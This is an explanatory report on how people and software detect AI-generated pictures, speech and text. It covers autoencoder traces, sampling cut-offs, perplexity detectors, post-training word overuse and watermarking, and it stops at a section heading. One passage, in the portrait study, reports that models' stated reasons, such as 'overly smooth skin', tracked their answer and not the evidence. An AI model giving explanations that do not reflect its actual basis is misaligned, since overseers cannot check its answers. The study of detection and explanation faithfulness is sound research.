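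Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain what follows from this. Write a photograph as x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is the noise, and suppose that the latent grid z records s but nothing about n. The rebuilt picture with the smallest squared error is the average of all photographs that fit z, for the same reason that grey was the best guess for the lost black-or-white pixel. The total variation in photographs splits into two parts:

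Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The rebuilt picture keeps the scene but loses the photograph's noise. Suppose that in the narrowest stripes, which are the highest frequencies, the scene contributes 1 unit of power and the noise 4. The photograph then has 5 units there and the rebuilt picture has 1. In wide stripes, where the scene might contribute 1,000 units, losing 4 makes almost no difference. The rebuilt picture therefore looks the same but has too little power at high frequencies.

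The derivation assumes an autoencoder trained mostly on squared error, but modern autoencoders also use perceptual and adversarial losses. An adversarial loss rewards plausible grain, so a decoder may add some back, though not the original camera's grain. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore tested the effect experimentally. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 made larger errors on photographs with more fine detail (a correlation of 0.94), and the correlation was almost the same for two later generators, SDXL and FLUX.1.

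### Real photographs that detectors call fake

Inpainting can be used to test what detectors respond to. In inpainting, a generator redraws a chosen part of a photograph, such as a nose or a parked car, and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. If the generator is a latent diffusion model, the rest also changes slightly because the whole photograph passes through the model's autoencoder. In the 30,000 photographs that Nebioglu and colleagues edited, the chosen area typically covered about 4% of the picture, but 43% of the total change in pixel values was outside it.

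On their scale, the complete edit shifted the spectrum of this supposedly untouched background by 18.4, and passing the photograph through the autoencoder without generating anything shifted it by 17.9. The autoencoder alone therefore accounts for about 97% of the shift, and the diffusion process, which does the generating, contributes almost none of it.

They then varied the parts of an edited picture separately and ran the detector that Corvi and colleagues had published in 2022.

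| Picture | Generated content? | Background from the autoencoder? | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | no | no | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | no | yes | 91% |
| Edited photograph | yes | yes | 89% |
| Edited photograph with the real content put back | no | yes | 88% |

Replacing all the generated content with real content lowered this detector's rate by one percentage point, so the generated content made little difference. Four of the six detectors in this comparison shifted by only one or two points, but the other two relied more on content. When the autoencoder's trace was absent but the generated content remained, most of the detectors and both commercial services in the study did little better than guessing.

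This is stronger evidence than the usual correlation between a detector's scores and some feature, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. It also means that a flag from such a detector is good evidence that an autoencoder processed the file, but weak evidence that anything in the scene is invented.

The trace was weaker in the newer generators. The background change was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for SDXL and 1.63 for FLUX.1, a 2024 model whose latent grid stores 16 numbers at each position instead of 4. The detector's accuracy on ordinary edits fell in the same order, from 95% to 92% to 88%. This fits the explanation, since storing more numbers at each position can preserve more fine detail, but only three models were tested and none is recent. Nebioglu and colleagues could not make the same comparison for closed commercial editors, which redraw the whole picture and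 do not let the user mark out an area.

### People notice some of it too

Nebioglu and colleagues also showed pictures to 153 people, who judged 20 each, one at a time and without a time limit. They recognised 63.8% of the ordinary edits, but only 56.2% of edits that had the same kind of generated content and no trace in the background. People evidently used the background trace too, so it was visible in some pictures.

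Participants flagged 56.2% of the edited pictures, which is further above guessing than the paper suggests. They called only 28.4% of real photographs edited, so guessing at that rate would have caught only 28.4% of the edits. Their sensitivity, d', fell from 0.92 to 0.73. On a set with equal numbers of real and edited pictures, that corresponds to a modest drop in accuracy, from about 68% to 64%, far smaller than the detectors' drop.

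Almost all of the drop in human recognition came from photographs of faces and street scenes. Recognition fell by 15.5 points for face photographs in which the edit did not touch the face, by 5.2 points for street scenes, and by 0.6 points for indoor scenes, which could easily be chance. Yet by the spectral measure, edited indoor scenes differed more from real ones (23.4) than edited face photographs did (15.3). People are very good at noticing that a face looks slightly off, but they inspect something like a carpet's texture less closely. How easily people notice a trace therefore depends on what the picture shows as well as on the size of the change.

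Image-quality models offer another way to study how closely these traces relate to what people see. Streaming services and social networks use these models to predict how good a picture will look to viewers. In *Perceptual Classifiers*, Durbha, Sureddi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to use the unchanged internal measurements of five such models to distinguish real pictures from those made by Stable Diffusion. They then tested it on pictures from eight generators, most of which were not used in training.

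The best of the five, CONTRIQUE, reached an average accuracy of 90.0%, slightly above the 89.5% of the strongest purpose-built detector in the comparison. Its measurements come from training to recognise types of distortion, such as blur and compression, not from human ratings. Its accuracy therefore does not show that generated pictures differ from real ones in ways that matter to human viewers. The two models whose measurements did come from human ratings had the lowest accuracies, 65.6% and 60.0%, mostly because they misclassified many real pictures as fake.

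On a second collection, the two models trained on people's ratings scored 71.9% and 77.9%, so what they learned from the ratings did carry some information about whether a picture was generated. The five models also differ in design and training pictures, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap. The safest reading is that a generator's traces resemble ordinary distortions, which people can see when they are strong. Software trained specifically on distortions can also measure weak ones.

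### What a speech generator's last stage leaves behind

Many speech generators work in two stages. The first turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. The second, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform, the sequence of numbers that drives a loudspeaker. In a common setup, the spectrogram has 80 bands and about 86 time steps per second, while the waveform has 22,050 values per second. The vocoder must therefore produce 256 values for each time step, and it often does this by lengthening the sequence several times, for example by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2.

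Sound has one dimension, so the arithmetic of the four-value row applies directly. Doubling the rate from 11,025 to 22,050 values per second adds a copy of a 1,000 hertz component at 11,025 − 1,000 = 10,025 hertz. If the doubling repeats each value, the copy is about 17 decibels weaker than the original, and a hissing "s" could easily mask it. In a vocoder, the doubling happens before the numbers become sound, and later layers can weaken or strengthen the copies, so the arithmetic shows where to look for a trace but not how strong it will be in a particular system.

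The spectrogram also leaves out detail, like the latent grid of a picture. Its frequency bands usually widen towards high frequencies, as the ear's do, so near the top one value covers hundreds of hertz and the vocoder has to generate the detail within it. The spectrogram usually omits phase too, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Listeners are insensitive to many changes in phase, but software can measure them.

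A genuine recording can also pass through a vocoder, for instance when a program cleans up a noisy call by resynthesising the voice. A speech detector that responds to the vocoder would then label the genuine recording as generated, the same mistake the picture detectors make.

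## What does generated text carry that readers miss?

Readers can see every letter of a text, unlike the finest detail in a picture, so the traces they miss in generated text are mostly in word frequency. A program can count how often a writer used a likely word instead of an unlikely one, and it can measure a small excess of particular words across many texts. Both traces come from how language models choose words and how developers train them.

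### How a language model picks a word

A language model uses the text so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 of them. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the most likely tokens after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

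The other tokens share the remaining 0.28. Each one is very unlikely, but together they come up often, and some make no sense in context. If the senseless ones have a combined probability of 1% at each step, the chance that a 200-token passage avoids them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Readers notice such mistakes, so developers usually exclude the least likely tokens.

*Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) describes the two common ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the shortest list of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.7, the list after "President" has three tokens and stops at "Donald", because their probabilities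 add up to 0.72. After scaling, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15. The length of this list changes with the context, whereas a fixed list of k tokens may be too long after a word with few sensible continuations and too short where hundreds of nouns would fit.

Human writers sometimes choose a word outside the model's 40 most likely, but a top-40 sampler never does. Suppose that people do this one time in ten. The probability that a ten-word human sentence contains no such word is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so a sentence without one is ordinary. For a 50-word human passage, the probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A program with access to the model's probabilities could therefore flag every 50-word passage that lacks such words. It would catch all the generated passages and wrongly flag about one human passage in 200. No single sentence looks odd, so a reader would have to notice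 that unlikely words were missing from the whole passage.

The arithmetic assumes that word choices are independent, which they are not, and that the program has the right model and all the text before the passage. Most detectors lack at least one of these.

### Text that fools people and not machines

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compares human readers with detectors on text from GPT-2. The researchers generated the text with top-40 sampling, nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, and sampling with no cut-off. For each method, they paired 250,000 generated passages with 250,000 human ones from the web, then dropped those shorter than 192 tokens (roughly 150 words), which left about 200,000 of each. The human passages came from the same source as GPT-2's training data, so a detector could not succeed just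 by learning a difference in genre. In the main comparison, each generated passage started from one word of human-written text. The researchers trained a separate detector for each method, using BERT, a language model suited to classifying text.

The human judges were 22 university students who had gone through ten examples together. They answered after reading the first 16 tokens of a passage, and again each time the excerpt doubled, until they reached the full length. Crowd workers without this preparation had scored only about 50%.

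| Sampling method | Detector's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| No cut-off | 79% | 71% |

The students did worst on top-40 text, where the detector did best. People mostly caught errors of meaning. One passage that the students recognised as generated, but the detector missed, called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital. Top-40 sampling prevents many such errors, but it overuses common words. A simple program that counted words and ignored their order was right 79% of the time on top-40 text and only about 60% of the time on the other two kinds.

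The students gave about 75 to 90 judgements of generated text per method, which is enough to take the gap between 64% and 77% seriously, but the gap between 71% and 77% could easily be chance. Ippolito and colleagues also conclude more broadly that people get better at detecting generated text, and machines get worse, as more unlikely words become available to the generator. The contrast between top-40 and the other methods supports this, but the students' scores on those other two methods differ slightly in the opposite direction.

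Ippolito and colleagues also tried programs that looked up how high each word ranked in GPT-2's own list. By the arithmetic above, these programs should separate top-40 text from human text almost perfectly, but they were right only 52% to 69% of the time. The researchers suggest that their human passages were unusually similar to GPT-2's training data, which does not explain such a large shortfall.

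Detectors trained on one sampling method often failed on another. The one trained on top-40 text was right less than 44% of the time on text sampled without a cut-off, which is worse than guessing. It had probably learned to treat a shortage of rare words as a sign of machine text. GPT-2 uses plenty of rare words when sampled without a cut-off, so by that rule its text looked human. The detector trained on nucleus text was right 78% to 79% of the time on the other two kinds.

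Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) ran a larger version of this test in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, using a newer model, Llama 3.2, and 37 sampling settings. Detectors trained on nucleus text were right 93% of the time on nucleus text but 77% on text without a cut-off. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each. But when the researchers replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from other outlets, accuracy fell to 72% on average, so the detector had partly learned what its own human examples looked like. Truncation can't be the only trace, because a detector trained and tested on text without a cut-off was right 96% of the time.

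### Measuring how probable a text is

Some detectors need no training examples. They run a language model over a passage and measure how probable its words were, usually with the log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

Here L is the number of tokens. The result is low when the text consists mostly of words that the model rated as likely. Generated text tends to score low because a similar model produced it by choosing such words. This test is weak on its own. In the GPT-2 experiment, a cut-off on total probability was right only 61% to 65% of the time.

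Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model replaces two-word stretches until it has changed about 15% of the words, and repeats this to produce up to 100 variants, x̃. The score is

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

If a model wrote the passage, the model already rates its words as likely, so most changes lower the probability and d is large. People choose words for other reasons, so a change to their writing may raise or lower the probability, and d is closer to zero. This property is called probability curvature because d measures how steeply the probability falls around the passage.

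Researchers usually report such results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On fake news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removes the slow rewriting step by comparing each word with the alternatives at the same point in the text.

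A topic can make a text improbable whoever writes it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector that does not have the request finds "capybara" next to "astrophysics" and computes a high perplexity, which looks like the mark of a human writer. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar models:

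B = log PPL of the text under model 1 / log cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2

The cross-perplexity measures how improbable model 2's predictions are under model 1, on average, at each point in the same text. It indicates how high the perplexity would be if a machine had chosen the words. For the capybara text, the ratio was 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled the text as generated. In tests on ChatGPT's writing from that period, Binoculars caught more than 90% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones.

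These methods also work better when the sampler excludes more words. *DetectLLM* (2023) found this for almost all the methods it compared. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.99 on top-10 text, 0.92 on top-100 text and 0.64 on top-1000 text. Under some other settings it fell almost to 0. The generated texts in those settings still differed greatly from human ones, but in the direction that Binoculars treats as human, so someone who knew this could have separated them almost perfectly by reversing the rule.

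Newer generators have weakened the assumption that machine text is more probable than human writing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on three recent collections of text. One detector, Binoculars, had an average AUROC of 0.69, but scored 0.46 on one collection, slightly worse than guessing. In that collection, the older model Falcon-7B almost always assigned lower probability to the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B than to human writing, with an AUROC of 0.03. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 0.78. But *kNNProxy* (2026) reports an average of 0.97 for Binoculars on a different benchmark, so a detector's average score is hard to interpret without knowing which generators and texts were tested.

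Tang and colleagues' own method does not depend on whether a text is probable overall. It scores each word twice with one model, first using all the earlier text and then using only the word just before. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the score for a word x is

δ = log(p(x) / q(x)) − Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The first term is how much the earlier text raised the probability of the word the writer chose. The sum is the average rise if the model had chosen the word instead. The total δ over a passage, scaled for length and variability, gave an average AUROC of 0.95. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method caught 80% of generated texts, but only 37% of those from GPT-OSS-20B.

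Its scores also still worked after some editing. In a collection that included revised drafts, they separated texts by who wrote the first draft (0.89) much better than by who produced the final wording (0.66). This suggests that part of the trace is in the dependencies between words, which a later editor may leave largely unchanged.

### What post-training does to word choice

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it on example answers and on people's choices between alternative answers. This post-training narrows the range of words the model is likely to use.

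Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with a branching factor:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely options. Four words at 25% each give a factor of 4, while one word at 97% and three at 1% each give about 1.2. In Llama models, post-training divided the factor by 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

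The cut-off that produced such a clear trace in GPT-2's text was a setting that the user could change. In a model with a branching factor near 1, top-k or top-p sampling has little left to remove, because training has already narrowed the choice of next token. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why sampling settings matter less after post-training.

Limited evidence suggests that post-training makes generated text easier to detect, although one might expect it to make text sound more human. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that a detector based on variation in word probabilities was right 97.33% of the time for a base model and 100% for versions tuned on preferences or for reasoning. The test used only 600 texts, so a gap of under three points is weak evidence. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) also found that detectors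 tended to do better on text from post-trained models in general instruction-following tasks, though their performance varied between tasks.

Post-training also changes which words a model uses. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 and had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue each one from the halfway point. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of them were also more frequent than in the real abstracts.

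Juzek and Ward suspected that human raters slightly prefer such words and that training magnifies the preference. They recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the words they contained. They excluded nearly half the participants, and the rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. No one could see a preference this small in a single comparison, but a model trained on a very large number of comparisons could learn it.

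The evidence for that lean is weaker than it looks. The paper calls the result highly significant, but its test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Its other analysis accounts for each person rating many pairs, and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the lean only one and a half standard errors above 50%, which could well be chance. People also chose abstracts containing "nuanced", the word that had increased most, only 46.6% of the time.

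Other work locates the cause earlier in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models already give strongly repetitive answers after the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers but no ratings. It concludes that the repetition is latent in the base model, and that tuning can amplify it but not introduce it. Yang and colleagues report a compatible finding that a base model's branching factor dropped quickly when they gave it a short opening in the style of a tuned model. However, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI-written stories to preference data rather than the original training text. Both views may be partly right, since ratings could determine which of a base model's habits grow.

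### A trace that exists only across many texts

The word "delve" is a visible feature, because many people could spot it once they knew that ChatGPT overused it. But only counting can establish how much more often a whole literature uses it.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. Using a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic, they extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to estimate the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain it, q, and compared this with the actual share, p. The ratio p/q was 28 for "delves". The difference p − q was largest for common words, such as "potential", at 5.2 percentage points. Someone who read 100 abstracts from 2024 would see "potential" in about five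 more of them than the earlier trend predicted, and would have no reason to notice.

New topics also change vocabulary, but mainly through content words. In 2021, the peak year of the pandemic, 190 words appeared more often than expected, and almost all were content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 such words, of which 379 were style words, mostly verbs.

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and AI use is the only reason, then AI processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Kobak and colleagues obtained a higher minimum by measuring the excess share of abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights". The sets shared no words, so the close agreement is reassuring. The average, 13.5%,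 is a lower bound because AI-processed abstracts with none of the words do not add to it.

The bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for papers on computation from China. These differences may not match differences in actual use. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words.

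As Kobak and colleagues say, none of this identifies a particular abstract as AI-written. If 40% of abstracts would have contained a common word like "potential" without AI, and 45.2% did contain it, then 88% of the abstracts with the word would have had it anyway. For "delves", a ratio of 28 means that 27 of every 28 abstracts with the word are in excess of the trend, but that is an average over all authors, some of whom wrote "delves" long before ChatGPT existed. Others may have picked the word up from what they read, which the method cannot distinguish from direct use of AI. Even when AI did supply the word, it may only have corrected the English of a researcher who did all the work.

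## How well do people and machines now recognise AI output?

In published studies, people tell real pictures from generated ones with 54% to 85% accuracy. Detectors vary even more, and the same detector can catch nearly all the pictures from one generator and almost none from another. Much of the variation comes from which pictures the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

### People looking at pictures

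The 54% comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), a web experiment in which 165 people judged 20 pictures per session. The generated pictures came from Midjourney, and the researchers picked them to be difficult. People took an average of 7.3 seconds per answer and improved little when they tried again.

Microsoft ran a much larger online quiz. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that 62% of about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people were right. Participants did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. TechSpot reports 65% accuracy for pictures of people and says that the most convincing fakes came from GANs.

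Overall accuracy still sets a minimum for sensitivity (d'). If half the pictures are generated, an observer who favours neither answer and is right 62% of the time has a d' of 2 × z(62%), or about 0.6. An observer who favours one answer needs a higher d' to reach the same accuracy.

In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. As worded, these figures are the share of generated pictures that people caught, not their overall accuracy. Catching 54% is close to chance only if people also mistake about half of real photographs for generated ones. If they mistook 20%, their d' would be about 0.9.

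The drop from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret. If people wrongly flagged real photographs equally often in both cases, d' fell by z(71%) − z(54%), or about 0.45, whatever that rate was.

The share of generated pictures that people catch can understate how well they tell generated pictures from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants caught 58% of generated pictures of everyday scenes, but their overall accuracy was 69%. If half the pictures were real, they recognised about 80% of those. By contrast, Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes an experiment in which people did almost equally well on generated and real pictures, although individuals caught between 32% and 100% of the generated ones.

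| Test | Generated pictures caught | Real pictures recognised | Overall accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | – | – | 54% | at least 0.2 |
| Roca and colleagues | – | – | 62% | at least 0.6 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday scenes | 58% | about 80% | 69% | 1.05 |
| Kellogg Insight | 76% | 74% | 75% | 1.35 |
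| Kim and colleagues, adults aged 20 to 69 | 85% | 86% | 85% | 2.1 |

The subject of the pictures does not explain this range, because participants scored 54%, 65% and 85% in three tests that all used pictures of people. The lowest score came from pictures chosen to be hard. The highest came from a task that Kim and colleagues call narrow and clean, which used ordinary photographs from Flickr and versions of the same faces made by two generators. More than three quarters of their volunteers were also under 40, and weighting the five age groups equally would lower the average from 85% to 79%.

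Teaching people which cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy at recognising AI-generated faces, according to *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026).

### General models overtake people on portraits

Kim and colleagues gave the same portrait test to 19 vision-language models, general-purpose systems that accept pictures as well as text. The models and the 1,667 adults all saw four labelled examples and then judged one portrait at a time. The score was balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated pictures equal weight.

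The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026, and the best scored 87%, about level with adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later they tested five new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, about the same as those adults, but it had the highest sensitivity (d') of all, at 3.4, compared with 3.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.3 to 2.4 for the young adults.

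Despite that sensitivity, Claude Fable 5 did not score higher because it was too ready to call a portrait generated (criterion c = −0.97). It identified every generated portrait but also labelled 22.7% of real ones as generated. With the same d' and a neutral cut-off, it would have been right about 96% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was biased towards calling portraits real (c = 0.44), while people of all ages showed little bias either way (c near 0).

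This tendency matters more when only a small share of pictures are generated. At these rates, if 5% of the portraits in a feed were generated, about four in five of Claude Fable 5's flags would be wrong, compared with about one in four of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The paper's title says that models have not overtaken people in "calibration", meaning the position of this cut-off. The word more often refers to how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and in that sense the new leaders did well. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some June models were overconfident by almost 30 points.

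Models' answers also varied with the labelled examples they were given. Across six runs with different examples, the average model gave inconsistent answers on about a quarter of the pictures, though some of that was random variation between runs. Over the five runs with newly drawn examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both averaged about 92%, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% in one of them. General ability was a poor guide to performance on this test. Claude Opus 4.8, then a flagship model, scored 64.0%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%.

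The models' explanations were of little use to an overseer checking their answers. When an explanation mentioned overly smooth skin, the model's accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on generated portraits and 78 points lower on real ones. The phrase mostly accompanied the answer "AI", whether or not that answer was right. People's accounts of how they judged were not much more useful. Of nine visual cues on a checklist, only texture was associated with higher accuracy, by about 4 points, and people who said they relied on the eyes did slightly worse.

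Two features of the test favour the machines. Most of the adults took it on a phone, where they could not zoom in and the portraits were at most 450 pixels wide, although the files were 512 pixels wide. The portraits had also been online since August 2025, in folders that revealed which were generated, so newer models may have been trained on them. Kim and colleagues write that such contamination would strengthen their headline conclusion. That was true in June, when they concluded that models had failed to surpass young adults, but now that models are ahead, inflated scores could account for part of their lead. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of it, because the lead in sensitivity is large and appears in models from two companies. Testing with a fresh set of portraits would settle the matter.

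### Detectors built for the task

*MIRROR* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared people with specialised detectors on pictures from 27 generators. The 50 participants included ordinary users, computer-vision experts and specialists in detecting AI-generated pictures. For each picture, participants answered "real" or "AI-generated" and rated how realistic it looked, and the researchers recorded their response times.

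Their own detector, also called MIRROR, learns 4,096 typical patterns from 200,000 real photographs. It then tries to rebuild the features of a new picture from up to 128 of those patterns. Whatever it cannot rebuild counts as evidence that the picture is generated. A second round of training, on real and generated pictures, teaches it how to weigh that evidence.

Ordinary users scored 76.9%, computer-vision experts 88.3% and MIRROR 89.6%, but detection specialists scored higher still. Ten other detectors scored between 14.4% and 88.1%. Liu and colleagues call MIRROR's figure balanced accuracy, but several detectors scored exactly 0% on some generators' pictures. A balanced accuracy of 0% would mean that they also got every real photograph wrong, so the detectors' scores are much more likely to be the share of generated pictures they caught. A program that labelled every picture as generated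 would score 100% on that measure, so MIRROR's 1.3-point lead over the experts doesn't show that it is better at telling generated pictures from real ones.

Other results in the same paper support this reading. The detector UnivFD scored 80.0% on this collection, but its balanced accuracy on six standard collections averaged 62.7%. UnivFD may be catching generated pictures partly by flagging many real ones as generated.

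Detectors' scores also depend heavily on the generator:

| Detector | HunyuanImage 3.0 | GPT-Image | Imagen 4 | FLUX.1 Krea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 97.0% | 92.1% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| DDA | 98.9% | 63.1% | 80.8% | 23.1% |
| B-Free | 99.2% | 18.1% | 60.1% | 24.1% |
| DRCT | 93.3% | 2.5% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

No detector in the table is best on all four generators, and even MIRROR misses more than a third of the pictures from two of them. Testing these four detectors on HunyuanImage alone would make the problem look close to solved.

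Copying can similarly reduce a detector's accuracy. On the standard collections, light JPEG compression lowered the balanced accuracy of the detector AIDE from 74.1% to 58.4%. MIRROR's fell only from 94.0% to 93.8%.

Liu and colleagues selected the generated pictures that people found hardest, which were those that looked very realistic or took people unusually long to judge. They call this subset "human-imperceptible", but that is an overstatement because a slow answer can still be right. The detector MIRROR scored 89.5% on the subset, almost the same as on the whole collection, and another detector, UnivFD, scored 83.6%, up from 80.0%. If the detectors relied on the same flaws as people, their scores should have dropped.

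The averages count each generator equally, although one seems to have contributed only seven hard pictures, because every detector's score on its pictures is a multiple of one seventh. There are also exceptions to the averages. For some of the strongest commercial generators, MIRROR did worse on the pictures that people found hard. Its score fell from 92.1% to 81.5% on GPT-Image and from 63.5% to 52.5% on Imagen 4. So what is hard for people and what is hard for machines overlap somewhat. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap with portraits. People did worse on ChatGPT-4o's than on Imagen 3's (80.4% against 88.9%), and so did 15 of the 19 models.

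### Changes that people notice first

A simple program can compare two files and find a difference of one brightness level in one pixel, but a vision-language model can overlook changes that are obvious to people.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the smallest change to a picture that each of 20 models could detect. Each model was given an original picture and a slightly altered copy and asked whether it could see a difference, and the test was repeated with stronger alterations. The threshold was the first level at which the model answered yes and continued to do so at the next levels, with an explanation that did not contradict the answer. Twelve people did a comparable test in a laboratory.

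Measured in these levels, people's thresholds were lower than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model overall, by 26% for distortions such as blur and noise, 41% for changes of viewpoint in a 3D scene, and 89% for inserted content. For example, people noticed faint lettering laid over a picture at an opacity of about 2%, while the model needed about 20%.

The 26% is an average over very different results:

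| Alteration | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Colour | 4.2 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 |

Lower numbers mean the observer noticed a smaller change. People and models did equally well on blur, people did much better on the next four, and models did better on JPEG compression. The JPEG result is expected, because JPEG's designers chose its rounding steps to suit human eyes. JPEG's scale also has 100 levels instead of 50, so it dominates the average. Without JPEG, people's average threshold was about 63% lower than that of either model.

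The procedure probably helped the people, who looked for the level at which a picture began to flicker. Flicker makes small changes much easier to see, but the models received two separate pictures. Naming the kind of distortion in the question lowered the blur thresholds of the four models tested this way by an average of 38%, so the models missed some distortions because they weren't looking for the right thing. These thresholds are weak evidence about current models, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best score on portraits rose by almost 6 points in four weeks of 2026.

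### Readers and text detectors

Some of the best human results come from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-generated. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. It did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even though some of the articles had been altered to hide their origin. Readers who seldom used such models did little better than guessing.

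The five readers achieved the near-perfect score as a group. If five readers make independent mistakes and each is right 92% of the time, their majority vote will misjudge between one and two articles in 300 on average. Real readers tend to misjudge the same articles, so these five were probably individually right somewhat more than 92% of the time, but they need not have been almost perfect.

They relied on typical AI vocabulary and on qualities such as formality and lack of originality, which people can notice without special tools. The students who judged GPT-2's output in 2019 had seen only ten examples and did much worse. The two results do not measure progress, because the students judged different texts from a much weaker generator, but the results fit the idea that long exposure teaches readers what to notice.

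Like picture detectors, text detectors have trouble with new generators. In the 2026 tests by Tang and colleagues, both Binoculars and the team's own stronger method did far worse on some recent generators than on others.

Experience and age greatly affect human accuracy. A change of generator can lower people's accuracy by perhaps 10 to 20 points, and a specialised detector's by 90. A detector's average score therefore poorly predicts its performance on a generator that was not in the test. Results also go out of date quickly. Models overtook young adults in July 2026, but on portraits that were already a year old.

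## Can signals be placed where only machines perceive them?

Accidental traces change whenever developers change the generator, so a detector that relies on them can fail without warning. Developers can give detectors a more stable signal by adding a watermark to every output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to papermakers in thirteenth-century Italy. The wires in their moulds left the paper thinner in places, forming a design that people could see by holding the sheet up to the light. Digital watermarks, which require software to read, followed in the early 1990s, mainly to trace copied media. Some film watermarks let investigators identify the cinema, and even the seat, where someone made an illegal recording.

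### Perceptual coding in reverse

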